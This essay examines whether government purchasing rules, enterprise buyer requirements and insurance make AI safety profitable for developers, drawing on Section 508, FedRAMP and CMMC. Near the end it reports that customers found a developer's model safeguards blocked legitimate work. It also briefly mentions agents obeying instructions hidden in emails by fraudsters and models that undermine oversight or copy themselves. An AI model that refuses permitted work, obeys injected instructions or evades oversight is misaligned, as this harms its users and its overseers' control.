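# Government and Enterprise Purchasing Requirements as Commercial Incentives for AI Safety

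## How purchasing terms create incentives for an AI developer

Procurement is how an organisation chooses its suppliers and sets the terms of their contracts. Large buyers also use it to change how their suppliers behave. Walmart and Apple, for instance, set requirements on labour conditions and environmental performance that affect whole supply chains. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as four ways in which markets could govern artificial intelligence. US federal agencies, the military and large companies now buy AI systems, and some of them attach conditions to the purchase. Can such conditions make safety profitable for a company that is racing its rivals?

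A developer that delays a release for more safety testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Gan (2026) models this pressure economically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe that its speed creates. In the model, a racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe, added up) by at least 0.083. Without the contest for leadership, a cut of 0.0075 would be enough. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

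Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of any real company's behaviour. Gan also leaves income from customers out of what the labs compete for, to isolate the race. If purchasing terms matter, it is because customers' money also influences developers.

### Where a safety demand can enter a contract

Federal purchasing in the United States illustrates the mechanism well because its rules are public and its stages are distinct. An agency plans the purchase, publishes a solicitation (the document stating what the agency wants and how it will choose a bidder), evaluates the proposals and awards the contract. It then accepts and pays for the work, and later renews the contract, lets it end or terminates it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting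 officers, covers one AI contract term at nearly every step. The term requires AI systems to be truthful and politically neutral, which has little to do with catastrophe, but an agency could put a different requirement through the same steps.

When planning a purchase, Energy Department officials decide whether it involves AI, and the office that wants the system completes an impact assessment. A system rated high-impact needs the chief AI officer's written agreement, a legal review and cybersecurity approval before the contract is awarded. An agency can stop a risky purchase at this stage, but these checks give bidders little to compete on.

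Under *Subpart 15.3* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, evaluators must judge competing proposals solely on the factors listed in the solicitation. A developer that tests its models far more thoroughly than its rivals therefore gets no credit in the scoring if none of those factors covers testing. The agency must also tell bidders whether the non-price factors together count for significantly more than price, about the same or significantly less.

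Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, distinguishes two forms a demand can take when a buyer evaluates bids. A floor is a pass/fail condition that a supplier must meet to be eligible for the contract. A discriminator is an optional feature that improves a bid's score.

Which of these an agency can use depends partly on how it picks the winner. The FAR's *Subpart 15.1* describes a method in which evaluators check each proposal against minimum standards and then take the cheapest one that passes. They do not rank the proposals on anything except price. Only a floor has any effect there, and a developer that goes beyond the floor has spent the money for nothing. In the "tradeoff" method the agency may pay more for a better proposal, provided that it records why the benefit is worth the extra price. This leaves room for a discriminator. (Civilian agencies must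 avoid the cheapest-acceptable method as far as practicable when they buy mainly information technology or cybersecurity services, so AI purchases should often leave that room.)

*Decoding a Revolution* (Panichelli, 2026) describes another method in the text of the government's current FAR overhaul: the agency decides in advance to pay any fair and reasonable price for the proposal with the highest technical rating. A safety practice that counted towards that rating would be very valuable, since a rival without it could not compensate by offering a low price. These details may change, as *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Continues to Progress* (Perry and McCabe, 2026) reports that the council that maintains the FAR proposed rules in June 2026 revising more than 20 of its parts.

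Tillipman thinks that a discriminator is often the more powerful tool at first, because it changes what bidders do before anyone announces a mandate, and that "today's discriminator can become tomorrow's floor". Buyers can also drop floors. In July 2026 the Department of War suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), officials also told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside certification from solicitations and existing contracts. A developer deciding whether to spend money on meeting a floor has to allow for the chance that the buyer will drop it.

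Once a contract is awarded, the Energy Department's clause obliges the government to accept and pay for the work only if the contractor complies. If the contractor falls short, the government can send a written notice and set a deadline for the contractor to fix the problem at its own expense. If that fails, the government can withhold payment, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation or terminate the contract. The recorded failure may be the most expensive of these for a company that wants more federal work. It lowers the company's chance of winning later contracts, because the FAR requires agencies to weigh past performance in most sizeable competitive purchases.

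A buyer can also add new terms when it renews a contract. The department told its officers to add the clause to existing AI contracts where practicable, and no later than when they exercise an option to extend one.

### Materiality and flow-down

A safety term changes a supplier's behaviour only if breaking it has consequences for the supplier. A term is material when eligibility or payment depends on it. In federal contracting, whether a term is material also matters because of the False Claims Act. Under the Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. A supplier that bills for its work while hiding a material violation can be liable.

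The Energy Department's clause labels its AI requirements "material", which helps but does not settle whether they are. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), in which a Massachusetts clinic allegedly billed a public health programme for counselling by unlicensed and unsupervised staff. The Court held that a supplier can be liable for concealing a violation even if the requirement was not an express condition of payment, and that making it an express condition is not enough by itself. The test is whether the violation would really bear on the government's decision to pay. For example, if the government buys health services and also requires American-made staplers, using a foreign stapler does not automatically make the bill fraudulent. If officials pay a claim in full while they know of a violation, that is very strong evidence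 that the requirement was not material.

An agency can weaken an AI safety clause by failing to enforce it. Suppose that an agency requires a set of tests, learns that the developer skipped them and pays anyway, perhaps because it badly wants the model. The agency could still use its ordinary contract remedies, but it would have damaged its own case under the False Claims Act, and other suppliers would notice.

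How far a term reaches also depends on whether it flows down, meaning that the main supplier must pass it on to its own subcontractors. The Energy Department's clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier. This matters for AI because agencies often get a model through a cloud platform, a reseller or a systems integrator. Tillipman points out that main suppliers have a reason to pass terms on even when the government does not require it, because they certify compliance themselves and a failure further down the chain can make that certification false. They therefore add duties such as incident reporting and cooperation with audits to the agreements under which they use a developer's models. As a result, a developer may be subject to the government's terms through its customers even if it never signs a government contract.

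### Three things that people call safety

So far, "safety demand" has meant almost anything a buyer might ask for. Buyers and developers use "safety" to mean at least three different things, and purchasing terms affect each one differently.

Buyers who ask for AI safety often mean that the product should be reliable and keep their data secure. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, introduced an AI clause in October 2026 that is mainly about safeguarding government data, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Customers suffer when a product fails in these ways, so they have an obvious reason to pay to prevent it.

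*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits. The developer, however, may underinvest, because it chooses how much to invest before it bargains over fees, and the fees do not fully repay it for the value its safety work creates. A published purchasing requirement should help, since the developer then knows before it invests that a sale depends on meeting it. The model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

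Safety can also mean limits on what the customer does with the model, which developers impose by contract or through technical safeguards. Because these limits restrict the buyer, the buyer may prefer a supplier with fewer of them. Purchasing power can therefore discourage safety in this sense.

Catastrophic-risk practices, by contrast, are steps a developer takes to guard against mass-casualty misuse, loss of control over an AI system or theft of model weights (the learned parameters that make up a model). Examples include testing for dangerous capabilities, securing the weights and limiting how the developer uses its own strongest models internally. Some of these practices can delay a release, and most of the people they protect are not party to the contract. Evidence that customers reward one kind of safety may not apply to another. For example, evidence that banks pay for data security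 would show very little about whether anyone pays for dangerous-capability tests.

### When a practice pays

A developer that cares only about profit will adopt a safety practice for the sake of a contract when

profit on the contract × change in the chance of winning it > cost of the practice + cost of delay.

The cost of the practice is what the developer spends on staff, computing power and outside assessors, and the cost of delay is what it loses by releasing a model later.

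In a hypothetical example, a $500m contract earns a 40 per cent margin, or $200m in profit. A safety practice costs the developer $15m directly and $60m through delay, for a total of $75m. The buyer can treat the practice as a discriminator, which counts in a bidder's favour, or as a floor, which every bidder must meet.

| | Discriminator | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning without the practice | 30% | 0% |
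| Chance of winning with the practice | 50% | 50% |
| Change in the chance | 20 points | 50 points |
| Value of the change | $40m | $100m |
| Cost of the practice, with delay | $75m | $75m |
| Does the practice pay? | No | Yes |

A developer that adopts the practice has the same chance of winning in both columns. One that refuses can still bid and often win under a discriminator, but a floor disqualifies it. With these costs, the practice has to raise the chance of winning by more than 37.5 percentage points to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect from one scoring factor among several.

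A floor can also fail if the practice costs more than a bidder can expect to gain. With three evenly matched bidders, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so meeting the floor is worth about $67m to each, less than the $75m the practice costs. One of them might drop out, and the practice would then be profitable for the other two. If the practice cost more than the $200m of profit, nobody would bid, and the buyer would have to weaken the floor or buy nothing. Similarly, Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level set by regulation raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

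The number of buyers matters as much as the form of the demand. A developer usually pays for a practice once and can then offer it to every customer. Two contracts like the one above, each with a 20-point discriminator for the same practice, are together worth $80m, so the practice is profitable. If the two buyers ask for different tests, the developer has two sets of costs, and perhaps neither test is worth paying for. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to agree on common requirements.

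The $60m for delay is the weakest number in the example. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is about $5.7 billion a month. Losing 1 per cent of one month's revenue to a delay would cost the company about $57m, and the entire $500m contract is worth less than three days of revenue. If a delay put market leadership at risk, as in Gan's model, the cost could be far larger than any single contract. Under a floor, every rival that wants the contract has to do the same work, so each loses less ground to the others by waiting. That advantage shrinks if an important rival decides it does not need the customer.

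The condition also assumes that a developer either adopts the practice or does not, but a developer could promise the practice and do a cheap version of it. Doing so would save most of the $75m, which will tempt the developer whenever the buyer is unlikely to find out.

People who write about AI purchasing disagree about how it affects developers' incentives to make AI safe. One view is that the US government buys enough, and that its preferences become requirements often enough, to make safety profitable. Another is that business customers already pay for safety because they do not want to build on products that might fail. A third is that a supplier's own safety limits are a risk to the buyer, who should use its purchasing power to remove them. The most pessimistic view is that buyers will pay to protect themselves but not to prevent harm to others.

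## The view that government buying can make safety profitable

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the US government has power over its suppliers that no ordinary customer has, because it is the largest buyer and also writes the purchasing rules and decides who may compete for federal business. It can therefore call a safety process voluntary and still get most suppliers to take part, since few of them want to be the one that stayed out.

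Tillipman's test case is the executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order lets developers volunteer frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) for government assessment before release, and does not authorise compulsory licensing. OpenAI promised within days to comply, partly for political reasons. The detailed terms were not yet written, so cooperative firms could help write them, and a working voluntary scheme is a good argument against a compulsory one. The leading developers also had a commercial incentive, because they sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) reported a month before the order that the administration was using federal contracts to influence the developers.

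Tillipman thinks this power works but dislikes how the government uses it. In Tillipman's view, deals between agencies and individual suppliers are good at getting suppliers to comply but bad at limiting the government's own use of AI. The claim that safety can be profitable adds that if taking part in a safety process wins contracts, developers have a commercial reason to take part.

### Three routes to a requirement

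The most formal route is a statute. Congress can require agencies to buy only products that meet a certain standard, as it did with accessibility for people with disabilities.

The president can also act without Congress. An executive order leads to memos from the White House budget office, then to changes in the FAR or to "deviations", which let an agency depart from the FAR without waiting for an amendment. This process can be quick. President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in July 2025, and within a year the Department of Energy had turned it into the contract clause on truthful and neutral AI.

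The least formal route needs no new rule. An agency can make participation in a government evaluation a scoring factor in a solicitation, and a contracting officer can consider it when judging whether a bidder is responsible enough to hold a contract. Main contractors can also require their suppliers to participate.

Tillipman expects participation to influence purchases even where no solicitation mentions it. Most agencies cannot judge a frontier model's hacking abilities, and no agency wants to have chosen the model behind a major incident, so officials will rely on a central assessment if one exists. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI. A developer could show the result of one assessment to every agency,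 which would spread the cost of the assessment over many contracts.

### Section 508: accessible technology

In 1986 Congress told agencies to follow guidelines for buying office technology that people with disabilities could use. The guidelines appeared in October 1987, but agencies applied them inconsistently for the next decade. The *Electronic and Information Technology Accessibility Standards Economic Assessment* (2000) attributes this partly to the law's lack of an enforcement mechanism. Consultants prepared the assessment for the U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that writes accessibility standards. They also found a flaw in the purchasing rules. If a specification did not mention accessibility, an official had no grounds for paying extra for it and was supposed to buy the cheaper product.

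Congress amended Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act in August 1998 to require enforceable accessibility standards. The U.S. Access Board issued them in December 2000 and they took effect in June 2001, according to its *Celebrating 25 Years of Section 508 Standards* (2026). From then on, 15 years after the first statute, the technology that agencies developed, bought, maintained or used had to be accessible unless this would impose an undue burden. National security systems were exempt. The duty fell on agencies, not manufacturers, but people could now file complaints against, or sue, an agency that bought inaccessible products.

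The consultants estimated that the standards would cost society between $177m and $1.07 billion a year, with general office software as the largest item. They suspected the software estimate was too high, because companies were already adding accessible features faster than expected. The board revised the standards in 2017, together with guidelines for telecommunications equipment. It estimated that the two would cost $182.4m a year, according to GAO's *Architectural and Transportation Barriers Compliance Board* (2017), a review by Congress's audit office. The benefits it could express in money, which it estimated only for the revised standards, were $72.4m. Neither the consultants' estimate nor the board's includes a monetary value for civil rights, which were the main reason for the law.

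The best evidence that the requirement affected commercial products comes from a Microsoft manager, who had reasons to be positive about it. *Federal Regulation Creates Economic Incentives For Competition, Innovation Among Technology Companies* (Ruby, 2003) identifies the key step as a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, which industry and government devised together. Companies used it to state how each product met or missed the standards, and posted it online, where other customers and competitors could read it. Microsoft built a single version of each product for government, business and home users, so a feature it added for federal buyers reached everyone. US states and universities adopted similar purchasing policies. In April 2003 a European commissioner said that a European mobile phone maker had named Section 508 as its main reason for considering accessibility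 at all.

The technology that federal agencies themselves use has improved less than this suggests. In the General Services Administration's (GSA) *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment*, which surveyed 212 agencies and their components, the average score for conformance with the standards was 1.96 out of 5. Fewer than half of the agencies' most used products and pages conformed fully. GSA's *Findings* on purchasing suggest why. While 48 per cent of agencies almost always put accessibility requirements into solicitations, only 30 per cent almost always checked what the supplier delivered. Agencies that handled accessibility better in purchasing did not have noticeably more accessible technology.

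The survey relies on agencies' self-reports and covers websites they built as well as products they bought, so it does not measure how much commercial software improved. It does show that a clear public standard with the force of law can go largely unchecked for 25 years. Suppliers quickly learned to fill in the form, which mattered more than whether it was accurate.

### FedRAMP: cloud security

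The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) started in 2011 as budget-office guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. A provider implements a published set of security controls, has an outside assessor test them and then receives an authorisation that other agencies can reuse. It must keep scanning for weaknesses afterwards. Authorisation soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government, and Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022. FedRAMP is Tillipman's clearest example of a preference that became a requirement before any statute made it one.

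The programme caused delays because it struggled to process the growing number of applicants, and some agencies got around the queue by using services it had not authorised, according to Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study. If the government lacks the staff to administer a minimum requirement, the requirement delays careful suppliers, while others may get the business anyway.

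FedRAMP was also less likely than Section 508 to change what ordinary customers buy, because cloud companies can build a separate environment for the government. Amazon and Microsoft both run regions reserved for it. AI developers already benefit from such arrangements. Agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, so, as Mitch and colleagues point out, the developers do not have to apply the full set of controls to their internal development systems. Those systems also hold model weights, so a thief could steal the weights from them.

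### CMMC: defence contractors' cybersecurity

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. The Pentagon later required contractors that held such information to follow a set of security practices, and it took their word that they did. In 2019, its inspector general audited a sample of these contractors and found that some had no multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), while others managed known software weaknesses poorly or left the sensitive information badly protected.

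The Pentagon responded by no longer relying on contractors' own assurances. The first version of CMMC, released in 2020, had five levels and required an outside assessor's certificate at every level. Contractors objected, and in late 2021 the Pentagon cut the levels to three and allowed firms with the least sensitive information, and some in the middle level, to assess themselves. Tillipman says industry pushback narrowed the scheme and delayed its introduction for years. The rule that put the revised version into contracts took effect in November 2025, 15 years after the executive order, and eight months later the department suspended the next phase.

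A contractor that had invested early to meet the strict 2020 version of CMMC would have gained little over rivals that waited. CMMC requirements extend to subcontractors far down the defence supply chain. But they protect government information on contractors' own networks, so they bring little benefit to the contractors' commercial customers.

### Proposals for AI

Advocates of using federal money to reward AI safety disagree about whether to begin with rewards or with a floor. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, makes the case for rewards. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, starts from politics: Washington sees AI as a race with China and has little appetite for mandates, whereas tax credits and purchasing preferences do not ask anyone to vote for restricting American companies. The proposal has four parts:

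- a tax credit for developers' research on safety;
- a tax credit for customers who use AI services with a safety certificate, perhaps 10 per cent of the price;
- an "AI Safety Charter", under which developers that lead on safety get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data;
- public honours, such as a presidential medal and a safety leaderboard.

The research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Those companies had plenty of money, and the Act changed where they spent it. Arbel thinks AI labs are in the same position, and cites OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team 1 or 2 per cent.

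A research credit would lower the direct cost of a safety practice, but not the cost of delay. In the hypothetical $500m contract, even if a credit repaid the whole $15m direct cost, the developer would still lose $60m by waiting, while a preference that added 20 percentage points to its chance of winning would be worth only $40m. The customer credit could be a much stronger incentive because it covers commercial sales. If half of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue for the third quarter of 2026 had qualified for a 10 per cent credit, customers would have saved $850m in three months. The Treasury would have had to pay for this, so it would be very important for the certificate to be accurate.

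Arbel accepts that it is hard to tell safety research from work that only makes models more capable, and proposes attestations and audits. Arbel also argues that no lab would bother with an elaborate scheme to misuse a modest subsidy. That is less convincing, since a lab could simply relabel work it was going to do anyway.

Others would start with a minimum safety requirement. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to President Trump on 11 May 2026 asking the administration to make federal contracts conditional on a completed evaluation before release and a "greenlight" from the reviewers (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026). In *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (Godoy, 2026), Reuters described the aim as withholding lucrative contracts from companies whose models fail.

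The rule would cover developers that had spent at least $100m on computing power for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earn at least $500m a year from AI. Reviewers would look first at cyberattacks and at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson lists areas that might be reviewed later, including models that undermine human oversight, copy themselves or do AI research autonomously, and the developer's own high-impact internal use of a model. These concerns are much closer to catastrophic risk than accessibility or cloud security.

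The penalty is still only the loss of federal business. A developer that failed the review could release its model to everyone else unless Congress went further. Carson wants Congress to create a permanent enforcement office that could impose fines. The letter also asks for incident reports whether or not a model is on the market, because outsiders had already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model without permission, which a review before release would not have caught.

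RAND's proposal resembles FedRAMP more closely. Mitch and colleagues sketch a "SecureAI" programme that the budget office would create by memo and the FAR would make binding, with an enlarged FedRAMP office to run it. A developer would go through these steps:

1. The office sets a low, moderate or high level according to how agencies will use the model and how sensitive the data is.
2. An accredited outside assessor tests the developer's security.
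3. The developer submits a security plan.
4. The office grants or refuses authorisation, which might last two years.
5. The developer reports incidents, scans for weaknesses and undergoes further audits, and the office can suspend or revoke the authorisation.

At the high level, developers would have to reach the top step of RAND's five-step scale for protecting model weights. Unlike FedRAMP today, the programme would examine the developer as well as the cloud service that hosts the model. It would cover only security, not tests for dangerous capabilities.

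RAND's researchers rate this approach "medium" for the security it would achieve and for likely compliance, and rate a regime based on a new statute "high" on both. Developers could choose not to sell to the government, or apply only for the low level, and the fear of driving them away would limit how strict the programme could be. The levels also depend on the government's data and how it uses the model, so a developer could sell an exceptionally dangerous model for personnel work under the low level, even though its weights would be just as valuable to thieves.

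### How far the precedents carry over

Suppliers could read the Section 508 standards, the FedRAMP controls and the requirements behind CMMC before spending money to meet them. The June 2026 order gives AI developers much less information. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so developers cannot plan their spending around the threshold. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process remained confidential.

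The label also does not certify safety. Tillipman stresses that a covered model is one the government considers capable enough to need special handling. A developer can advertise only that it took part in the process, and a careless developer that took part could advertise the same thing.

Tillipman proposes keeping test questions, attack methods and threat intelligence secret, but publishing the methodology, accrediting outside assessors and letting CAISI run the public side. This would restore much of what made the older programmes usable. It would also reverse the policy at the time Tillipman wrote, when officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order.

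Changing who runs the process would do less to fix the lack of mature tests. An assessor can check whether a program works with a screen reader or whether a network requires multifactor authentication. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists what a federal framework for frontier AI would need but still lacks: evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and of AI systems improving themselves, and a body of certified assessors. Building these would take several years. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they choose. This is true of most of the testing a buyer can see, but not of all testing, since CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased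 models.

Defenders reply that incomplete standards can still be useful. Arbel would begin with common-sense criteria and update them once or twice a year, and argues that rewards would fund the research needed for better standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have CAISI and its parent agency develop the methods that contracts would then depend on. These replies are strongest for cyberattacks, where testers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. They are weaker for loss of control, where there is no agreed measure and a simple early criterion might reward developers for passing a test that has little to do with the danger. Changing the criteria also carries a risk, since it made sense for suppliers to wait when CMMC's requirements kept changing.

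Frontier AI may suit this kind of pressure better than cloud security did in one respect, because training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for the government. If the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release and fixes what it finds, all its customers benefit, as Microsoft's customers did from accessible software. This applies only to work on the model itself, since a developer can still reserve its best security for a government environment or adjust safeguards for one customer.

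The older programmes also had a different purpose. Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes and found that those tied to government contracts existed to protect government information. The regimes meant to prevent catastrophes at chemical plants and nuclear reactors used legislation that bound every covered operator, whether or not it sold to the government. The researchers attribute this to firms having too little incentive to guard against harm that falls mainly on outsiders. A purchasing condition can provide some of that incentive, but only for firms that want the contract.

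Tillipman responds that contractors rarely walk away from the government and usually fight over the terms. The record supports this, but the terms became weaker in the CMMC fight. AI developers are better placed than most defence contractors to win such a fight, because leading developers have a large commercial market while specialist arms suppliers have few other customers.

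## The view that business customers already pay for safety

Some people in the AI industry think private companies that buy AI reward careful developers without any push from government. The best-known advocate of this view is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI cared too much about commercial products and too little about safety. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic then found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, which he said "value trust and reliability."

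On this view, business customers want safer models because they are exposed when a model fails. A bank that builds a customer service agent on another company's model has to answer to its clients and regulators for what the agent does. If the agent leaks account details, or obeys instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email, the bank bears much of the loss. It will therefore prefer a supplier whose models are predictable and hard to manipulate, and many of the techniques for making models predictable come from safety research. A careful developer wins the bank's business, and its rivals have to become more careful to compete. Anthropic calls this kind of competition a "race to the top".

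The main evidence for this view is Anthropic's commercial success. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, the owner of xAI, and credited the lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Anthropic tells buyers on its *Claude Enterprise* sales page that the product meets the data retention, access and auditing policies that typically stop companies from adopting AI, and that the same practices protect its own most sensitive research.

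Anthropic's rivals also try to attract businesses with promises that protect the customer. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its Copilot products generate, if the customers had used the built-in content filters and guardrails. Google and OpenAI made similar copyright promises within a few months. OpenAI also tells business customers that it does not train on their data by default.

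Anthropic is an awkward test of this view because it does not aim only at profit. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the filing a US company must make before it first sells shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic may therefore adopt an expensive safety practice to serve that purpose rather than because customers pay for it. Customers' requests, and the changes Anthropic makes when they complain, are better evidence of customer demand for safety.

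### What large buyers ask for

A large company usually begins vetting a supplier with a security questionnaire. Standard versions contain hundreds of questions about how the supplier encrypts data, where it stores the data, who can see it, which other firms handle it and what happens after a breach. The supplier answers the questions itself. A questionnaire written for ordinary cloud software may not cover how an AI model behaves.

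Buyers then ask for evidence from outsiders. The most common document is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a supplier's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months. The accountant might check that the supplier removed departing employees' access on time. An AI developer could pass without testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

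ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An auditor checks that the system exists and that the organisation follows it and corrects problems. The standard does not limit how dangerous a model can be, so a developer can hold the certificate and still accept a risk that outsiders would consider much too high, as long as it has assessed the risk and recorded its decision.

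AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Testers try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by feeding it malicious instructions or trying to get it to give false answers. The section on society requires safeguards against cyberattacks and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is unusual among the documents a corporate buyer is likely to request. But the company that needs the certificate is typically the agent's seller, which may have built the agent on another developer's model. In that case, the seller can add its own filters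 but cannot secure the developer's weights or control how the developer uses its models internally.

Contract terms cover what happens when something goes wrong. An uptime commitment of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a supplier that misses it usually owes the customer a credit against future bills. Incident terms require the supplier to tell the customer about a breach within a fixed time. An indemnity requires the supplier to cover specified claims against the customer, most often over copyright.

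Microsoft's copyright promise had the useful side effect of giving customers a reason to keep the filters on, since those who switched them off lost its protection. A supplier could attach the same condition to safeguards against misuse. Uptime terms, however, can give a supplier that wants to look dependable a reason to make its safeguards less sensitive, because a safeguard that wrongly stops an agent halfway through a job is much like an outage for the customer.

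Nearly everything in this list therefore concerns the customer's data, operations and legal exposure. These demands put pressure on developers and probably make AI products better. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that buyers have persistent trouble with reliability and security, so developers that improve either one have a selling point.

### Insurance

Insurers could extend this pressure to harms that customers do not bear. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for careless practices and refuse to cover the worst risks. Cyber insurers already ask applicants about multifactor authentication and backups before quoting a price.

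An example shows why this would matter for catastrophes. Suppose that a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. (Axios reported that Anthropic might go public at a valuation above $1 trillion.) The expected harm is $100bn, but the developer's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $10bn. They would be unwilling to spend $30bn on removing the risk, even though this would prevent $100bn of expected harm. If the developer had to buy full cover, the insurer would charge at least $100bn, and the $30bn would pay for itself in lower premiums.

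But no insurer could write that policy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own filing says a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, to cover. Insurers also price risks from past losses, and there have been no losses of this kind.

For smaller harms, insurers can take the easier option of excluding AI from cover. From January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Exclusions create some demand for specialist policies, whose sellers may set conditions such as AIUC-1. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to care how the customer or the developer manages the risk. Insurance will probably improve the reliability of business agents before it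 does anything about dangerous models.

### What buyers tell survey researchers

Supporters of this view often cite a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that had invested in Anthropic. In September and October 2024 the firm surveyed 600 people who make IT decisions at US companies with at least 50 employees. Among those who had switched language models, 46 per cent cited "security and safety considerations" as a reason, 44 per cent cited price and 42 per cent cited performance.

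The result is weaker than it first looks. Respondents could give several reasons, and the top three are too close together to rank. A sample of 600 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and presumably fewer than 600 had switched, which would make the margin larger. The wording of the answers is a bigger problem. People worried about leaked customer records and people worried about engineered pandemics would have chosen the same answer, and at an ordinary company the first worry is surely far more common. Capability was also split across two answers, one of which, expanded capabilities, was cited by 41 per cent.

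Menlo itself cited capability when explaining changes in the market. Anthropic's share of business use had doubled from 12 to 24 per cent in a year, and Menlo explained that some companies had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the strongest model available.

In mid-2025 Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders and found that only 11 per cent had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Menlo concluded that performance drove switching. If so few customers switch, a developer with a poor safety record is less likely to lose them than talk of a race suggests. The record could still matter when a company first chooses a supplier.

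Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025. Security and cost had become more important in choosing a model, relative to accuracy and reliability. One explanation was that several models were now good enough for most tasks. This gives some support to the argument about trust, because it suggests that buyers compare models on other things once they are similar in ability. But buyers also compare cost, so a developer whose safety work raises its prices could lose on cost what it gains on security.

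Both firms profit when businesses buy more AI, and each had invested in a leading developer. To settle the matter, a survey would need to ask companies how much more they had actually paid for data protection, for reliability and for testing for dangerous capabilities, each separately. Without such a survey, developers' dealings with their customers are better evidence than customers' survey answers.

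### Customers who objected to refusals

Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 were the Mythos and Fable series. Their safeguards detected risky requests, for example in biology or hacking, and gave more restricted responses to them. Customers complained that the safeguards blocked too much legitimate work.

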